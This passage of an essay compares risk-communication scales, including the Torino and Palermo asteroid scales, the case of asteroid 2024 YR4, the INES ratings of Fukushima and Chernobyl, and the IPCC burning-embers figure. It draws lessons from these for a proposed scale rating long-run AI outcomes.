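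Their main complaint was that the scale uses only whole numbers. Two nearly identical predictions can fall on either side of a boundary and look very different, while predictions that differ enormously can share a level. Their list of past cases includes two asteroids that were both at level 1. Asteroid 1997 XF11 once had a one-in-50,000 chance of hitting the Earth in 2040 with an energy of about 240,000 megatons. The far smaller 2000 SG344 once had a one-in-500 chance of hitting in 2030 with about 1 megaton. Multiplying energy by probability gives an expected energy of 4.9 megatons for 1997 XF11, more than two thousand times the 0.0022 megatons for 2000 SG344.

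Neighboring regions of the chart can also have non-consecutive numbers, as when the 10-megaton asteroid goes from level 1 to level 3. This makes the size of a change even harder to interpret.

Another objection was that a collision in 90 days gets the same level as one in 90 years, and a collision more than a century away gets no level at all. The sloping lines also give more weight to small impacts than their expected energy justifies. A 1-megaton impact reaches level 1 at an expected energy of about 0.002 megatons, but a 1-million-megaton impact reaches it only at about 0.2 megatons, a hundred times as much. Level 0 also covers everything from a near-certain half-megaton impact to a remote chance of a global catastrophe, though specialists may want to study both.

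Chesley and colleagues proposed a continuous measure, the Palermo scale, which compares a possible impact with what asteroids and comets would be expected to do anyway. They start with the background frequency, the average number of impacts per year with an energy of at least E:

f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8).

For 10 megatons this is about 0.0048, or one impact every 210 years. They multiply f by T, the number of years until the possible collision, to get the background risk over that period. The relative risk is

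R = p / (f × T),

and the Palermo value is the logarithm of R to base 10. A value of 0 means that the predicted collision is as likely as a background impact of at least the same energy before that date. At −2 it is a hundredth as likely, and at +1 it is ten times as likely.

Dividing by time can change how specialists rank threats. In 2001, asteroid 2001 PM9 had a chance of about one in 600,000 of hitting the Earth in 2005 with an energy of about 11,000 megatons. It was at level 0 on the Torino scale, but its Palermo value of −1.49 was higher than those of several level 1 predictions because so little time remained for a background impact. Chesley and colleagues considered the opposite case, a one-in-a-million chance that the asteroid Eros hits the Earth about a million years from now. The expected energy is 160 megatons, but the Palermo value is only −3.9. They called the event a serious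 matter for future Earthlings but unremarkable compared with the background.

The Palermo scale is continuous, so it has no category boundaries, but its decimals can suggest too much precision. Chesley and colleagues noted that the impact probabilities may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, enough to change the Palermo value by at least one unit, though the error is usually much smaller.

They also needed boundaries in the end, because a continuous number lets people rank threats but doesn't determine who needs to hear about which ones. They suggested that values above 0 should come to the public's attention, that values between −2 and 0 are of moderate public interest, that values from −3 to −2 are for members of the public who follow the subject closely, that values from −5 to −3 are for professionals, and that anything lower is mostly academic.

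A designer could not simply copy this measure for long-run AI outcomes. The background frequency for asteroids comes largely from counting craters on the Moon, and there is no similar record of AI takeovers or unamendable constitutions. An expected loss, the counterpart of expected energy, needs no background frequency, but it does need a figure for the size of the loss, such as the panel's 60%.

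### When the public sees both numbers

Chesley and colleagues intended the Palermo scale for communication among astronomers and left the Torino scale for everyone else. But in July 2002, after NASA and others had posted technical data about a new asteroid, 2002 NT7, on public websites, British and American news media reported its Palermo value, which was the first to be positive. The asteroid was near the boundary between levels 0 and 1 on the Torino scale, so by that scale there was no cause for concern.

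Mulligan and Chapman, in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, compare this to calling an air crash in 2001 the worst transport disaster of the century. The Palermo scale was only a year old, so "first" meant very little. CNN switched to the Torino scale within hours, but its coverage remained confusing. New observations ruled out the collision within days.

They concluded that the public should see one scale and that experts should settle their disagreements elsewhere. They pointed out that seismologists had officially abandoned the Richter scale and that most people never noticed, because the newer magnitudes are similar numbers. They suggested a similar change for asteroids, defining the Torino level as the Palermo value plus 2.5, rounded to a whole number, with negative results set to 0. The public would keep familiar levels, and specialists would have a decimal value that could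 never contradict those levels.

Binzel saw less need to bring the scales together. He told Rayl that a scientist still has to interpret a Palermo value, while the Torino scale is like a decoder ring, with the interpretation done in advance. He thought any tool that helps people understand was good.

The 2002 scare is a reason to be careful with companion measures, but a weak reason to keep them secret. The International Astronomical Union's working group had considered keeping possible collisions quiet until astronomers had better data, but decided to publish after a few days of checking, even though reporters might treat every later correction as a mistake. If the data are public, people will find the specialists' number. Publishing the two numbers together, with a sentence explaining what each is for, would have given journalists in 2002 less reason to mistake a technical record for a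 disaster.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid 2024 YR4 is a much better documented case. Astronomers with the ATLAS survey in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. Three centers calculate impact probabilities independently: NASA's in California, the European Space Agency's (ESA's) in Italy, and another Italian system, NEODyS. All three found a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

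According to Borzych, the three impact probability estimates were within 20% of each other, but ESA and NEODyS rated the asteroid level 1 on the Torino scale and NASA's center rated it level 0. The ratings differed because the estimates were very close to the boundary between the two levels. An asteroid 60 meters across, with a typical density and an impact speed of 17 kilometers per second, would release about 10 megatons, and level 1 begins at a probability of 0.046% for that energy. On the Palermo scale, a 20% difference in probability changes the value by only 0.08.

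The disagreement lasted a few days, until new observations raised NASA's figure above the threshold too. Asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year, and most soon return to 0, but this one kept rising.

An asteroid's estimated chance of hitting the Earth can rise even if the asteroid is going to miss. Suppose its possible positions on the day of the encounter form a line 1,000 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on the line. The chance of a hit is then about 0.1%. If new observations cut the line in half and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles. It keeps rising as the line gets shorter, unless the Earth is no longer on the line, in which case it falls to zero. People who see the Torino level rise from 1 to 3 may think that things are getting steadily worse, even though the most likely next step is a sudden drop to 0.

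On 27 January 2025 all three centers agreed that the probability had passed 1%. The asteroid went straight from level 1 to level 3, because level 2 applies only to energies above 100 megatons. The only other asteroids to rise above level 1 were Apophis and 2004 VD17, which, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), spent three months at level 2 in 2006.

The probability peaked on 18 February, when NASA calculated it as 3.1%, ESA as 2.8% and NEODyS as 2.3%. NASA's figure was 35% higher than NEODyS's, a larger difference than in December, but this time every center gave the same level. Two days later the probability was well below 1%, and by 24 February it was 0.004% and the asteroid was at level 0.

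The timing depended partly on the Moon. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, report that a full moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February, and that large telescopes then supplied the measurements that removed the threat. Without new observations, the level stayed at 3 for about a week before the peak. The Apophis alert had lasted only a few days because astronomers found old images of the asteroid, but they found none of 2024 YR4 that could settle whether it would hit Earth.

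Its Palermo value at the peak follows from the formula. The energy was about 10 megatons, so f is 0.0048 a year. The possible collision was 7.84 years away, so f × T is about 0.037, and

R = 0.031 / 0.037 ≈ 0.83.

The Palermo value is the logarithm of 0.83, about −0.08, so the collision was almost as likely as a background impact of at least the same energy before the end of 2032. The value depends heavily on the asteroid's diameter, which astronomers at the time put between 40 and 90 meters. That range corresponds to Palermo values from about −0.5 to +0.3. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope later narrowed the estimated diameter to 60 meters, give or take 7.

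The asteroid stayed at level 3 for more than three weeks, even though its chance of hitting the Earth tripled in that time. Its Palermo value rose from about −0.6 to −0.08 over the same period. Under Mulligan and Chapman's formula, the asteroid would have scored 2.4 at its peak, which rounds to level 2, where NASA sees no cause for public attention. A slightly larger asteroid would have rounded up to 3, so their formula would still have had an awkward boundary, but in a different place.

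### Which number sets off a response

Governments and space agencies consider more than the Torino level when deciding whether to act. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which connects observatories and space agencies, warns of any predicted impact with a probability above 1% if the asteroid is more than 10 meters across (IAWN, 2024). The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a separate group of space agencies, has criteria for starting to plan a mission: a probability above 1%, an impact within 50 years, and an asteroid more than 50 meters across.

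2024 YR4 met both sets of criteria at about the time it reached level 3, so the criteria are easy to confuse with the level. The table shows how they differ. The asteroids other than 2024 YR4 are invented, with the same density and speed.

| Asteroid | Probability | Years until impact | Torino level | Palermo value | Warning | Mission planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 meters | 2% | 8 | 0 | −1.4 | Yes | No |
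| 60 meters (2024 YR4 at its peak) | 3.1% | 8 | 3 | −0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 60 meters | 3.1% | 80 | 3 | −1.1 | Yes | No |
| 2.8 kilometers | 0.9% | 8 | 6 | +3.4 | No | No |

The last row is the most troubling because level 6 is for threats of a global catastrophe with a probability below 1%, so no asteroid at that level can meet either set of criteria. The planning criteria are only guidance, and officials would surely not ignore a 0.9% chance of a global catastrophe. But a fixed 1% threshold makes sense mainly for the small asteroids that astronomers usually find. A threshold for AI outcomes would have the same weakness if it used one probability for both a brief disruption and the permanent loss of most of the future's value.

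On 29 January 2025, IAWN issued its first real warning, giving a 1.3% probability of impact, and the United Nations passed it on to member states the next day. The planning group met on 5 February and concluded that it was too early to recommend space missions. It planned to reconsider around the end of April or early May, when the asteroid would be too faint to observe.

The planners had good reason to wait, because another three months of observations would probably settle the question and a short delay would do little harm. If the observations had not settled it, the next chance to see the asteroid would have been in 2028, only four years before the possible impact. Borzych also reports that exercises had usually started planning at level 1, which he concludes is premature in practice. The group's decision depended on how soon better information would arrive, which neither the Torino level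 nor the Palermo value includes.

Specialists would have liked earlier radar observations. The Goldstone radar in California could have tracked the asteroid until about 29 December, and might have ruled out an impact before the asteroid reached level 1. But NASA's center confirmed level 1 only as that opportunity was closing, and radar astronomers do not routinely watch the list of risky asteroids. Borzych recommends exploring automatic alerts to observers whenever an asteroid reaches level 1. Some astronomers already treat level 1 as a prompt to observe, although the scale's inventor intended it for the public. The three centers had used the Palermo scale privately, checking their results with each other before posting them if the value was above −2.

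### News coverage and later proposals

NASA said little at first, because it expected the probability to fall and didn't want to overdramatize. ESA received a great many questions from journalists and advised European colleagues to point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of no impact. Journalists drew on NASA's staff or information for well over a hundred reports. NBC New York reported that the Torino scale had never had so much attention.

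Reporters often asked why the probability kept changing. Some headlines called the asteroid a "city-killer", and an amateur scientist published a map of where it might hit. The map was fairly accurate, but a newspaper redrew it to include several countries that were not on the original, and smaller papers copied the mistake. NASA had avoided publishing such a map because its staff thought a line across the Earth would give the wrong impression when nearly all of the asteroid's possible paths missed the planet.

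Borzych calls the episode generally a success for public relations, because the agencies were open and most of the coverage was accurate. That is a fair judgment of the coverage, but we can't tell from the tone of news articles what readers understood by "level 3". He recommends changes to alerts, staffing and the speed of publication, but does not ask for a new scale. He also proposes a web page of information approved in advance by NASA, which would show the Torino level beside the probability, estimated size and date of the close approach, so readers wouldn't have to look for the numbers behind the level.

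The levels may also need explaining more often. New telescopes should find about ten times as many near-Earth asteroids as current ones, and some experts expect up to one level 1 asteroid a month. Others expect fewer, because the same telescopes may rule out collisions quickly. In an interview with Wilkins (2025) for *New Scientist*, Binzel stressed that discoveries will increase while the likelihood of a significant impact remains low. People who count alerts could easily conclude that the danger has grown. A scale for AI outcomes could mislead people in the same way if researchers got better at finding ways for things to go wrong.

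Others have wanted to replace the Torino scale. According to the Space.com article *Asteroid Impact Threat*, a 2014 workshop on communicating asteroid risk recommended that IAWN adopt a nonprobabilistic scale. The workshop put forward the Broomfield Hazard Scale, which grades the effects of an impact. A graduate student proposed another public scale in a report for ESA, and IAWN says on its *Supporting Documents* page that many people think this scale would be more useful than Torino or Palermo. The agencies were still using the Torino scale when astronomers discovered 2024 YR4.

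On a scale that grades only effects, 2024 YR4's grade would have changed only if astronomers had revised its size, speed or likely place of impact. The public would have followed the probability separately, as many people did anyway. This separation seems more important for long-run AI outcomes than for asteroids, because AI forecasters may disagree much more about probability. The three asteroid centers work from the same observations, and even in late January, when they differed most in the figures Borzych reports, ESA's probability was only about twice NASA's. Two forecasters might put the chance of an unamendable AI constitution at 0.1% and 10%. If the level included probability, they could give this outcome very different levels even if they agreed on how bad it would be.

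## Setting boundaries and rating events: the International Nuclear Event Scale

Nuclear regulators rate an event after it happens, so they don't need to combine severity with probability as astronomers do on the Torino scale. But they have to compare very different kinds of event, and often have to publish a level before they know how much radioactive material has escaped.

After several accidents in the 1980s attracted worldwide media attention, governments wanted a consistent way to describe such events across countries. France and Japan already had scales, and the experts who designed INES drew on both. The current rules are in the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). Regulators call events at levels 1 to 3 "incidents" and those at levels 4 to 7 "accidents". Level 0 is for events with no safety significance.

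| Level | Name | Release, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 | Harm to people that is enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | Not used | One member of the public exceeds the legal annual dose |
| 2 | Incident | Not used | One member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts |
| 3 | Serious incident | Not used | One non-fatal radiation injury |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to 500 | One death |
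| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | 500 to 5,000 | More than three deaths |
| 6 | Serious accident | 5,000 to 50,000 | More than 30 deaths |
| 7 | Major accident | Over 50,000 | Not used |

A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second, and 10 millisieverts is roughly the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen.

### Three criteria and the highest level

Regulators check each event against three criteria and give it the highest level that any of them produces.

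One criterion is harm to people and the environment. For smaller events, regulators look at the doses people received and how many people received them. For accidents, they also look at the amount of radioactive material released, because doses alone could understate the severity. If officials evacuate a town quickly after a huge release, the residents' doses may be small, but a wide area may still be contaminated.

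Some radioactive materials are much more dangerous than others, so regulators convert each one to the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. They multiply cesium-137 by 40 and plutonium-239 by 10,000, and they count noble gases such as xenon as zero.

Another criterion, damage to radiological barriers, covers failures inside large facilities. The IAEA lists severe damage to a reactor core, such as a meltdown, at level 5 even if the containment building holds in the radioactive material and nobody outside is harmed.

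The remaining criterion is "defense in depth", the series of safeguards that should keep a single failure from becoming an accident. Cynthia Jones of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained in Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown?* that this criterion concerns how well the safety provisions worked and how close the event came to causing a problem. At some facilities, regulators count the remaining independent layers of protection. They can add a level for a poor safety culture. Without this criterion, nearly every event would be rated level 0, because most events involve faulty equipment or procedures and harm nobody.

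A level 3 rating can therefore cover very different events. One of the manual's examples is a worker who suffered severe radiation burns to one hand after a radioactive source fell out of its equipment. Kiger (2013), in *Fukushima Leak's 'Level 3' Rating*, gives two more. In 2005 a pipe ruptured at Sellafield in Britain and spilled about 20 tons of uranium onto the floor of a sealed area, and in 1989 a fire at Vandellòs in Spain caused safety systems to fail.

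Because an event gets the highest level it reaches on any criterion, regulators don't have to decide how many broken safeguards equal a death, and a good result on one criterion can't cancel a bad result on another. Under the same rule, the unamendable constitution would get the level its treatment of digital minds deserved, however well its human citizens lived.

But the rule still compares the criteria indirectly, because setting the levels meant deciding which results belong together. A release of 500 terabecquerels, four deaths, and a melted core that released nothing are each rated level 5. One of the manual's examples closely follows an accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, when scrap collectors broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source. The amount released was about a hundredth of what level 4 requires, but four people died, so the event is at level 5. It would still be at level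 5 if the release had also been large enough for level 5, because reaching a level on more than one criterion doesn't raise the rating.

The limit on defense in depth is more questionable. If safeguards fail but nobody is harmed, the event can't be rated above level 3, while a single death from radiation is rated level 4. A reactor that avoided another Chernobyl only because one valve worked would therefore rank below an accident that killed one worker. That ranking is reasonable for a scale that mainly informs the public about what has happened, but it is a poor guide to which events regulators should study most closely. People who rate AI incidents face the same choice between these purposes when safeguards fail but little harm follows.

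### Whether each level is ten times worse

The designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below it, and the IAEA still describes the scale to the public this way. If this were true of everything INES covers, a level 6 event would be about a hundred times as bad as a level 4, a comparison that can't be made on a scale that only ranks events.

The suggested boundaries for releases are 500, 5,000 and 50,000 terabecquerels, each ten times the last. The formal definitions are vaguer, using phrases such as "of the order of hundreds to thousands", because early estimates of a release are only approximate. The manual gives the exact figures to help countries rate events consistently.

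The rules for doses are similar. An event is at level 2 if one member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts, level 3 if ten people do, and level 4 if a hundred do. The steps for deaths are less regular. The fourth death raises an event from level 4 to level 5, and the thirty-first raises it to level 6.

Defense in depth has no such quantity. A regulator who raises an event's rating by one level for poor safety culture is judging how the plant was run, not estimating that the event was ten times as bad.

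Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, tested the levels against the cost of past events. They collected 174 accidents since 1946 and estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, including damaged property, evacuation, clean-up, fines and lost output, plus $6 million for every death. Only 72 of the accidents had an INES level. For these, they fitted a line to the logarithm of the cost:

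log₁₀(cost in millions of dollars) = 0.64 + 0.43 × level.

Each additional level multiplies the typical cost by 10^0.43, or about 2.7. Going from level 1 to level 7 multiplies it by about 380, whereas six tenfold steps would multiply it by a million. The costs of level 3 and level 4 events did not differ significantly, even though the scale separates incidents from accidents between those levels.

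Wheatley and colleagues also compared the levels with the amount of radioactivity released, where they had estimates, and found that each level corresponded to about 50 times as much as the level below. Each step is therefore much more than tenfold by release, although it is much less than tenfold by cost. The large steps in release are less surprising than they look, because some level 3 events were rated on other criteria and released almost nothing, and some of the largest release estimates are doubtful.

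The cost comparison fairly tests the scale against what the public is likely to understand by "ten times worse". It doesn't show whether regulators followed their own rules, because INES has no criterion for money, and a small leak near a city could cost more than a large one in a desert. The sample is also uneven, since 74% of the database's accidents in Western Europe had an INES level, but only 20% of those in North America did.

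### The Fukushima ratings

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Cooling failed, fuel in three reactors partly melted, and explosions damaged the buildings.

Merrifield (2011) gives the sequence of early ratings in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*. On 13 March, the day after an explosion at unit 1, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency rated the event at that unit level 4. A day later unit 3 exploded, and France's nuclear regulator argued for level 5 or 6. On 18 March the Japanese authorities rated units 1, 2 and 3 separately, each at level 5 for core damage, and rated unit 4 at level 3 because its spent fuel pool had lost cooling.

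Some outside analysts thought these levels were too low. Albright and Walrond, in *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, rated the whole accident at level 6. They objected to rating each reactor separately because the public was exposed to the combined radiation from all of them. They also pointed out that the authorities kept expanding the evacuation zone, and that much of the radiation in the first days might have gone undetected because monitoring equipment was broken or missing.

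On 12 April, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) raised the rating to level 7 and treated units 1 to 3 as one event. The announcement, METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), gives two estimates of the release. NISA based its estimate on an analysis of the reactors' condition, while Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission worked backward from radiation measurements.

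| Terabecquerels | Fukushima, NISA | Fukushima, Nuclear Safety Commission | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 130,000 | 150,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Cesium-137 | 6,100 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Cesium-137, converted to iodine-131 | 240,000 | 480,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Total in iodine-131 equivalent | 370,000 | 630,000 | 5,200,000 |

Both totals for Fukushima are far above the level 7 boundary of 50,000 terabecquerels. Combining the three reactors did not change the highest level, because at least one of them must have released a third or more of the total. Even by NISA's estimate, a third is more than 120,000 terabecquerels, which is enough for level 7. If each reactor had released 20,000 terabecquerels, only the combined total would have reached level 7.

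On these figures, the accident rates level 7 for its release, level 5 for the damage to the cores, and no higher than level 3 under defense in depth, however complete the loss of power and cooling was. Its overall rating is the highest of these, 7. In March the authorities could judge the damage to the cores but had no good estimate of the release, so they rated the accident at level 5. They raised the rating to 7 once they could apply the release criterion.

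KUNC's *Fukushima vs Chernobyl still not equal* (2011) reported that the rating changed because of new data on radiation released early in the crisis. Conditions at the plant had not become worse, and radiation around it was gradually falling. Three days after the announcement, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) warned that many people might misunderstand the change.

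Merrifield, a former NRC member who was then an executive at a nuclear engineering company, also thought the announcement had made people worry that the accident was getting worse. He called the rating a lagging indicator and argued that the authorities should have raised the level a week or two earlier. The government had announced plans to evacuate more areas the day before the rating was raised, which probably added to the worry.

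Under the INES manual's rules, regulators should base a provisional rating on what has occurred so far, even if something worse could follow, and nobody should use INES to decide on emergency measures. Even specialists sometimes treat a level as a warning, though. Albright and Walrond thought an accurate rating would give the public time to take precautions. An asteroid rises from level 1 to level 3 because a forecast has changed, but a nuclear event often does so because regulators have learned more about what already happened. Someone who hears only the new number can't tell which of these has occurred. Ratings of long-run AI outcomes would be partly forecasts and partly records, so when a level changes, whoever publishes it should explain which part has changed.

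### Two accidents at the top level

Chernobyl released 8 to 14 times as much as Fukushima, by the estimates in the announcement, but both are at level 7. INES has no higher level, so every release above 50,000 terabecquerels gets the same label. This saturation would be easy to remove for releases by continuing the boundaries in steps of ten. Level 8 would begin at 500,000 terabecquerels and level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would then be at level 9, and Fukushima would be at level 7 by NISA's estimate or level 8 by the Commission's.

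Merrifield suggested that level 7 might be too high for Fukushima. Debris from Chernobyl's burning reactor had entered the jet stream and spread over a much larger area. People living near Chernobyl had also stayed for days and eaten contaminated food, whereas Japan evacuated residents promptly. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) added that Fukushima's cores were still largely protected, while Chernobyl's whole reactor had exploded with no containment structure.

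These are good reasons to distinguish the two accidents, but not to lower Fukushima's level. At level 6, it would share a label with accidents that released less than a seventh as much. Both are rated 7 because the scale's top level has no upper limit.

Japanese officials partly made up for this by announcing the releases in becquerels alongside the rating and stating that Fukushima's was about 10% of Chernobyl's. Both the IAEA and news reports repeated the comparison, so people who read beyond the headline could tell the accidents apart.

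The saturation is worse if we measure accidents by cost. A level 7 event typically costs about $4.5 billion on the line that Wheatley and colleagues fitted. Fukushima cost about 35 times as much, which would put it at level 10.6 on that line, and it accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents. When a few events cause most of the harm, distinctions at the top of a scale matter more than those at the bottom, but INES has three levels for incidents and only one for everything beyond 50,000 terabecquerels. A scale for long-run AI outcomes would saturate in the same way if its top level included both extinction and futures of endless suffering.

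### A continuous magnitude for nuclear accidents

The geophysicist David Smythe proposed a scale without a top. Smythe (2011), in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale for quantification of severe and catastrophic*, events, defines the magnitude of an accident as

M = log₁₀(20 × R),

where R is the release to the atmosphere outside the site, in terabecquerels of iodine-131. The factor of 20 lines the numbers up with INES, so that a release of 500 terabecquerels, the upper limit of level 4, has a magnitude of 4.0. Each whole unit is a tenfold increase. Like the Palermo scale for asteroids, the magnitude is a decimal that can separate events with the same level.

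Smythe's most serious complaint was that INES mixes up magnitude and intensity. Seismologists use magnitude for the size of an earthquake and intensity for its effects at a particular place, so an earthquake has one magnitude but many intensities. The amount of radioactive material released is like a magnitude, and the dose people receive in a particular town is like an intensity. He wanted to measure the two separately, with Roman numerals for intensity.

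He calculated magnitudes for 33 accidents, including the following.

| Accident | Release, in terabecquerels | Magnitude | INES level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 5,200,000 | 8.0 | 7 |
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | 3,700,000 | 7.9 | 5 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 1,592,000 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | 1,000,000 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Windscale, Britain, 1957 | 1,786 | 4.6 | 5 |

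The next largest accident after these four, at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado in 1957, had a magnitude of only 5.2. Smythe inferred from the gap that an accident approaching magnitude 5 is likely to run out of control and become about a hundred times as large. He expected such a catastrophe every 12 to 15 years. Wheatley and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to the 15 accidents above magnitude 3.5 and also found that the four largest formed a separate group, with a p-value of 0.04.

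If the gap is real, INES hides an important fact about how accidents grow. But the evidence for the gap depends on the release figures for four accidents, and some of those figures are doubtful.

Three Mile Island is the most obvious problem. Official investigations found that nearly all the escaped radioactivity was in noble gases, which count as zero in the conversion to iodine-131 that Smythe adopted from the INES manual. In *Nuclear accidents*, Smythe defends his figure by noting that an accident's magnitude need not match its health effects, and by accusing the American authorities of suppressing evidence. The first reply doesn't explain the low INES level, because a release of 3.7 million terabecquerels would be rated level 7 regardless of its health effects.

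Kyshtym's magnitude is also uncertain. The INES manual gives a very similar accident as an example, the explosion of a waste tank at a reprocessing plant. The main material released was 1,000 terabecquerels of strontium-90, which regulators multiply by 20. The resulting 20,000 terabecquerels put the accident at level 6 and give it a magnitude of 5.6, inside Smythe's gap. Japan's April 2011 estimates for Fukushima give a magnitude of 6.9 to 7.1 instead of 7.5. With these changes, only Chernobyl and Fukushima are far above the rest, and two accidents are too few to show that catastrophes are a separate class.

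The magnitude still solves the saturation problem, and officials could correct it once they had a better estimate. But it covers only releases to the air, so it leaves out most contamination of water and assigns no value to a melted core inside an intact containment building. The two figures for Kyshtym also differ by 1.7 units, so the decimal place means little.

### Who decides the level

Countries use INES voluntarily and rate events on their own territory. Smythe worries about conflicts of interest, as do Wheatley and colleagues. Smythe wrongly calls the IAEA a trade association. Its members are states, although its statute does commit it to promoting atomic energy. Wheatley and colleagues complain that the IAEA publishes no historical database of ratings. They also found that INES levels dropped more than costs did after 1980, which may mean that regulators have rated recent events too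 low. However, INES didn't exist until 1990, so people rated the earlier accidents in hindsight, which could also explain part of the difference.

The IAEA says nobody should use the levels to compare countries or plants, because countries report minor events differently and serious ones are too rare for meaningful statistics. When a country shares an event through the IAEA's system, it also explains which rules led to the rating, so that officials elsewhere can understand it and answer questions. At Fukushima, self-rating delayed the final rating but did not lower it. The French regulator publicly disagreed with Japan's rating, and within a month Japan had given the accident the highest level on the scale.

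Regulators may issue a provisional rating before they know the details, then replace it with a final one. This lets them inform the public quickly, but the final rating can take a long time. METI's announcement described level 7 as a temporary assessment that an expert committee would review. Years later, *International Nuclear Event Scale (INES)*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, still listed the rating as provisional.

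A leak at the same plant in 2013 shows how confusing the changes can be. According to the Asahi Shimbun's report *NRA*, the plant's operator told Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, on 19 August that at least 120 liters of contaminated water had leaked. The regulator rated the leak level 1. The next day, workers found that the water in a storage tank had dropped by nearly three meters, so about 300 tons had escaped, roughly 2,500 times the first figure. On 21 August the regulator raised the rating to level 3. Mitev (2013) reported in *Japan NRA Revises Classification Of Water Tank Leak To INES Level 3* that the regulator was also concerned about the water's high radioactivity.

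The regulator then asked the IAEA for advice. The IAEA pointed out that Japan hadn't rated earlier leaks of this kind and might want to explain to the public why it was rating this one. It also warned against rating every similar leak during a recovery that could last 40 years. According to *Japan should stop 'confusing messages' on Fukushima* (2013), the IAEA thought a long series of low ratings would confuse people and suggested that Japan explain the leaks' significance in other ways.

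Outside experts disagreed about how much the new level mattered. Scott Burnell, a spokesman for the NRC, told Kiger that a move from 1 to 3 meant a greater impact on workers at the site, with no expected effects elsewhere. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the leak was "still the same mess", so it didn't matter much what officials called it.

The regulator's final rating for the leak was "not applicable", because incidents at a plant wrecked by a major accident are not necessarily comparable with incidents elsewhere (NRA, 2015). The designer of a scale for long-run outcomes must similarly decide in advance whether to grade a later event against the world as it was before an earlier disaster or as the disaster left it.

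The IAEA has extended the manual several times since 1990, for example to cover the transport of radioactive material. After Fukushima it began another revision. In April 2018, more than 70 participants from 51 countries and two international organizations reviewed a draft. According to the IAEA (2018), the draft updated the technical data behind the criteria and added a chapter on communicating with the public. The IAEA doesn't appear to have published that edition. In January 2026 the NRC reissued its directive, *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026), which still requires staff to rate events by the 2008 edition, in which level 7 has no upper limit.

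## Keeping kinds of harm apart: the IPCC reasons for concern

The IPCC publishes all five of its ratings of climate harm without combining them, whereas regulators who use INES publish only the highest level an event reaches.

The reason goes back to the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, in which governments agreed to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but didn't define "dangerous". Scientists can estimate how much coral will die at 2°C of warming, but whether that is dangerous also depends on how much people value coral, which research can't settle. The IPCC still took this view thirty years later. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions Supplementary Material* (O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues) includes a glossary for the IPCC's experts, which explains that scientific arguments alone cannot define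 dangerous interference.

In *Vulnerability to Climate Change and Reasons for Concern*, a chapter of the IPCC's Third Assessment Report (2001), Smith, Schellnhuber and colleagues grouped climate risks under five "reasons for concern". According to *Burning Embers* (2020), a history of the framework by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, the chapter team concluded that no single measure could capture all the risks that mattered to governments. Early drafts had three headings, for threatened systems, total global impacts and large singular events. The team later added extreme weather and the distribution of impacts.

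| Reason for concern | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Ecosystems and communities that depend on a particular climate and exist only in small areas | Coral reefs, mountain glaciers, Indigenous peoples of the Arctic |
| Extreme weather events | Harm to people, property and ecosystems from extremes | Heatwaves, droughts, wildfires, coastal floods |
| Distribution of impacts | Harm that falls mainly on particular groups or regions | Hunger in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia |
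| Global aggregate impacts | Worldwide totals | Money, lives affected, species lost |
| Large-scale singular events | Large, abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes | Collapse of an ice sheet, slowing of ocean currents |

The categories overlap. A drought that ruins harvests in Ethiopia is an extreme event, hurts people who were already poor, and adds to total global damage. Adding up the five ratings would therefore count some harms more than once.

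### The burning embers figure

The IPCC presents the ratings in a figure known as "burning embers". Each reason for concern has its own column, and the vertical axis shows global warming since the late nineteenth century. Each column's color changes with warming, from white through yellow and red to purple. A reader can see the risks at 2°C by finding that temperature on the axis and looking across the five columns.

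The 2001 version had rows instead of columns and stopped at red. Its designers used colors like a traffic light's but left out green because it would have suggested safety. The Fifth Assessment Report (2014) added purple. The IPCC's *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, a chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report (2022), defines the levels as follows.

| Level | Color | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | White | Scientists cannot detect any impacts and attribute them to climate change |
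| Moderate | Yellow | Scientists can detect impacts and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence |
| High | Red | Impacts are severe and widespread |
| Very high | Purple | The risk of severe impacts is very high, the impacts are largely irreversible or the hazard persists, and people or ecosystems have little ability to adapt |

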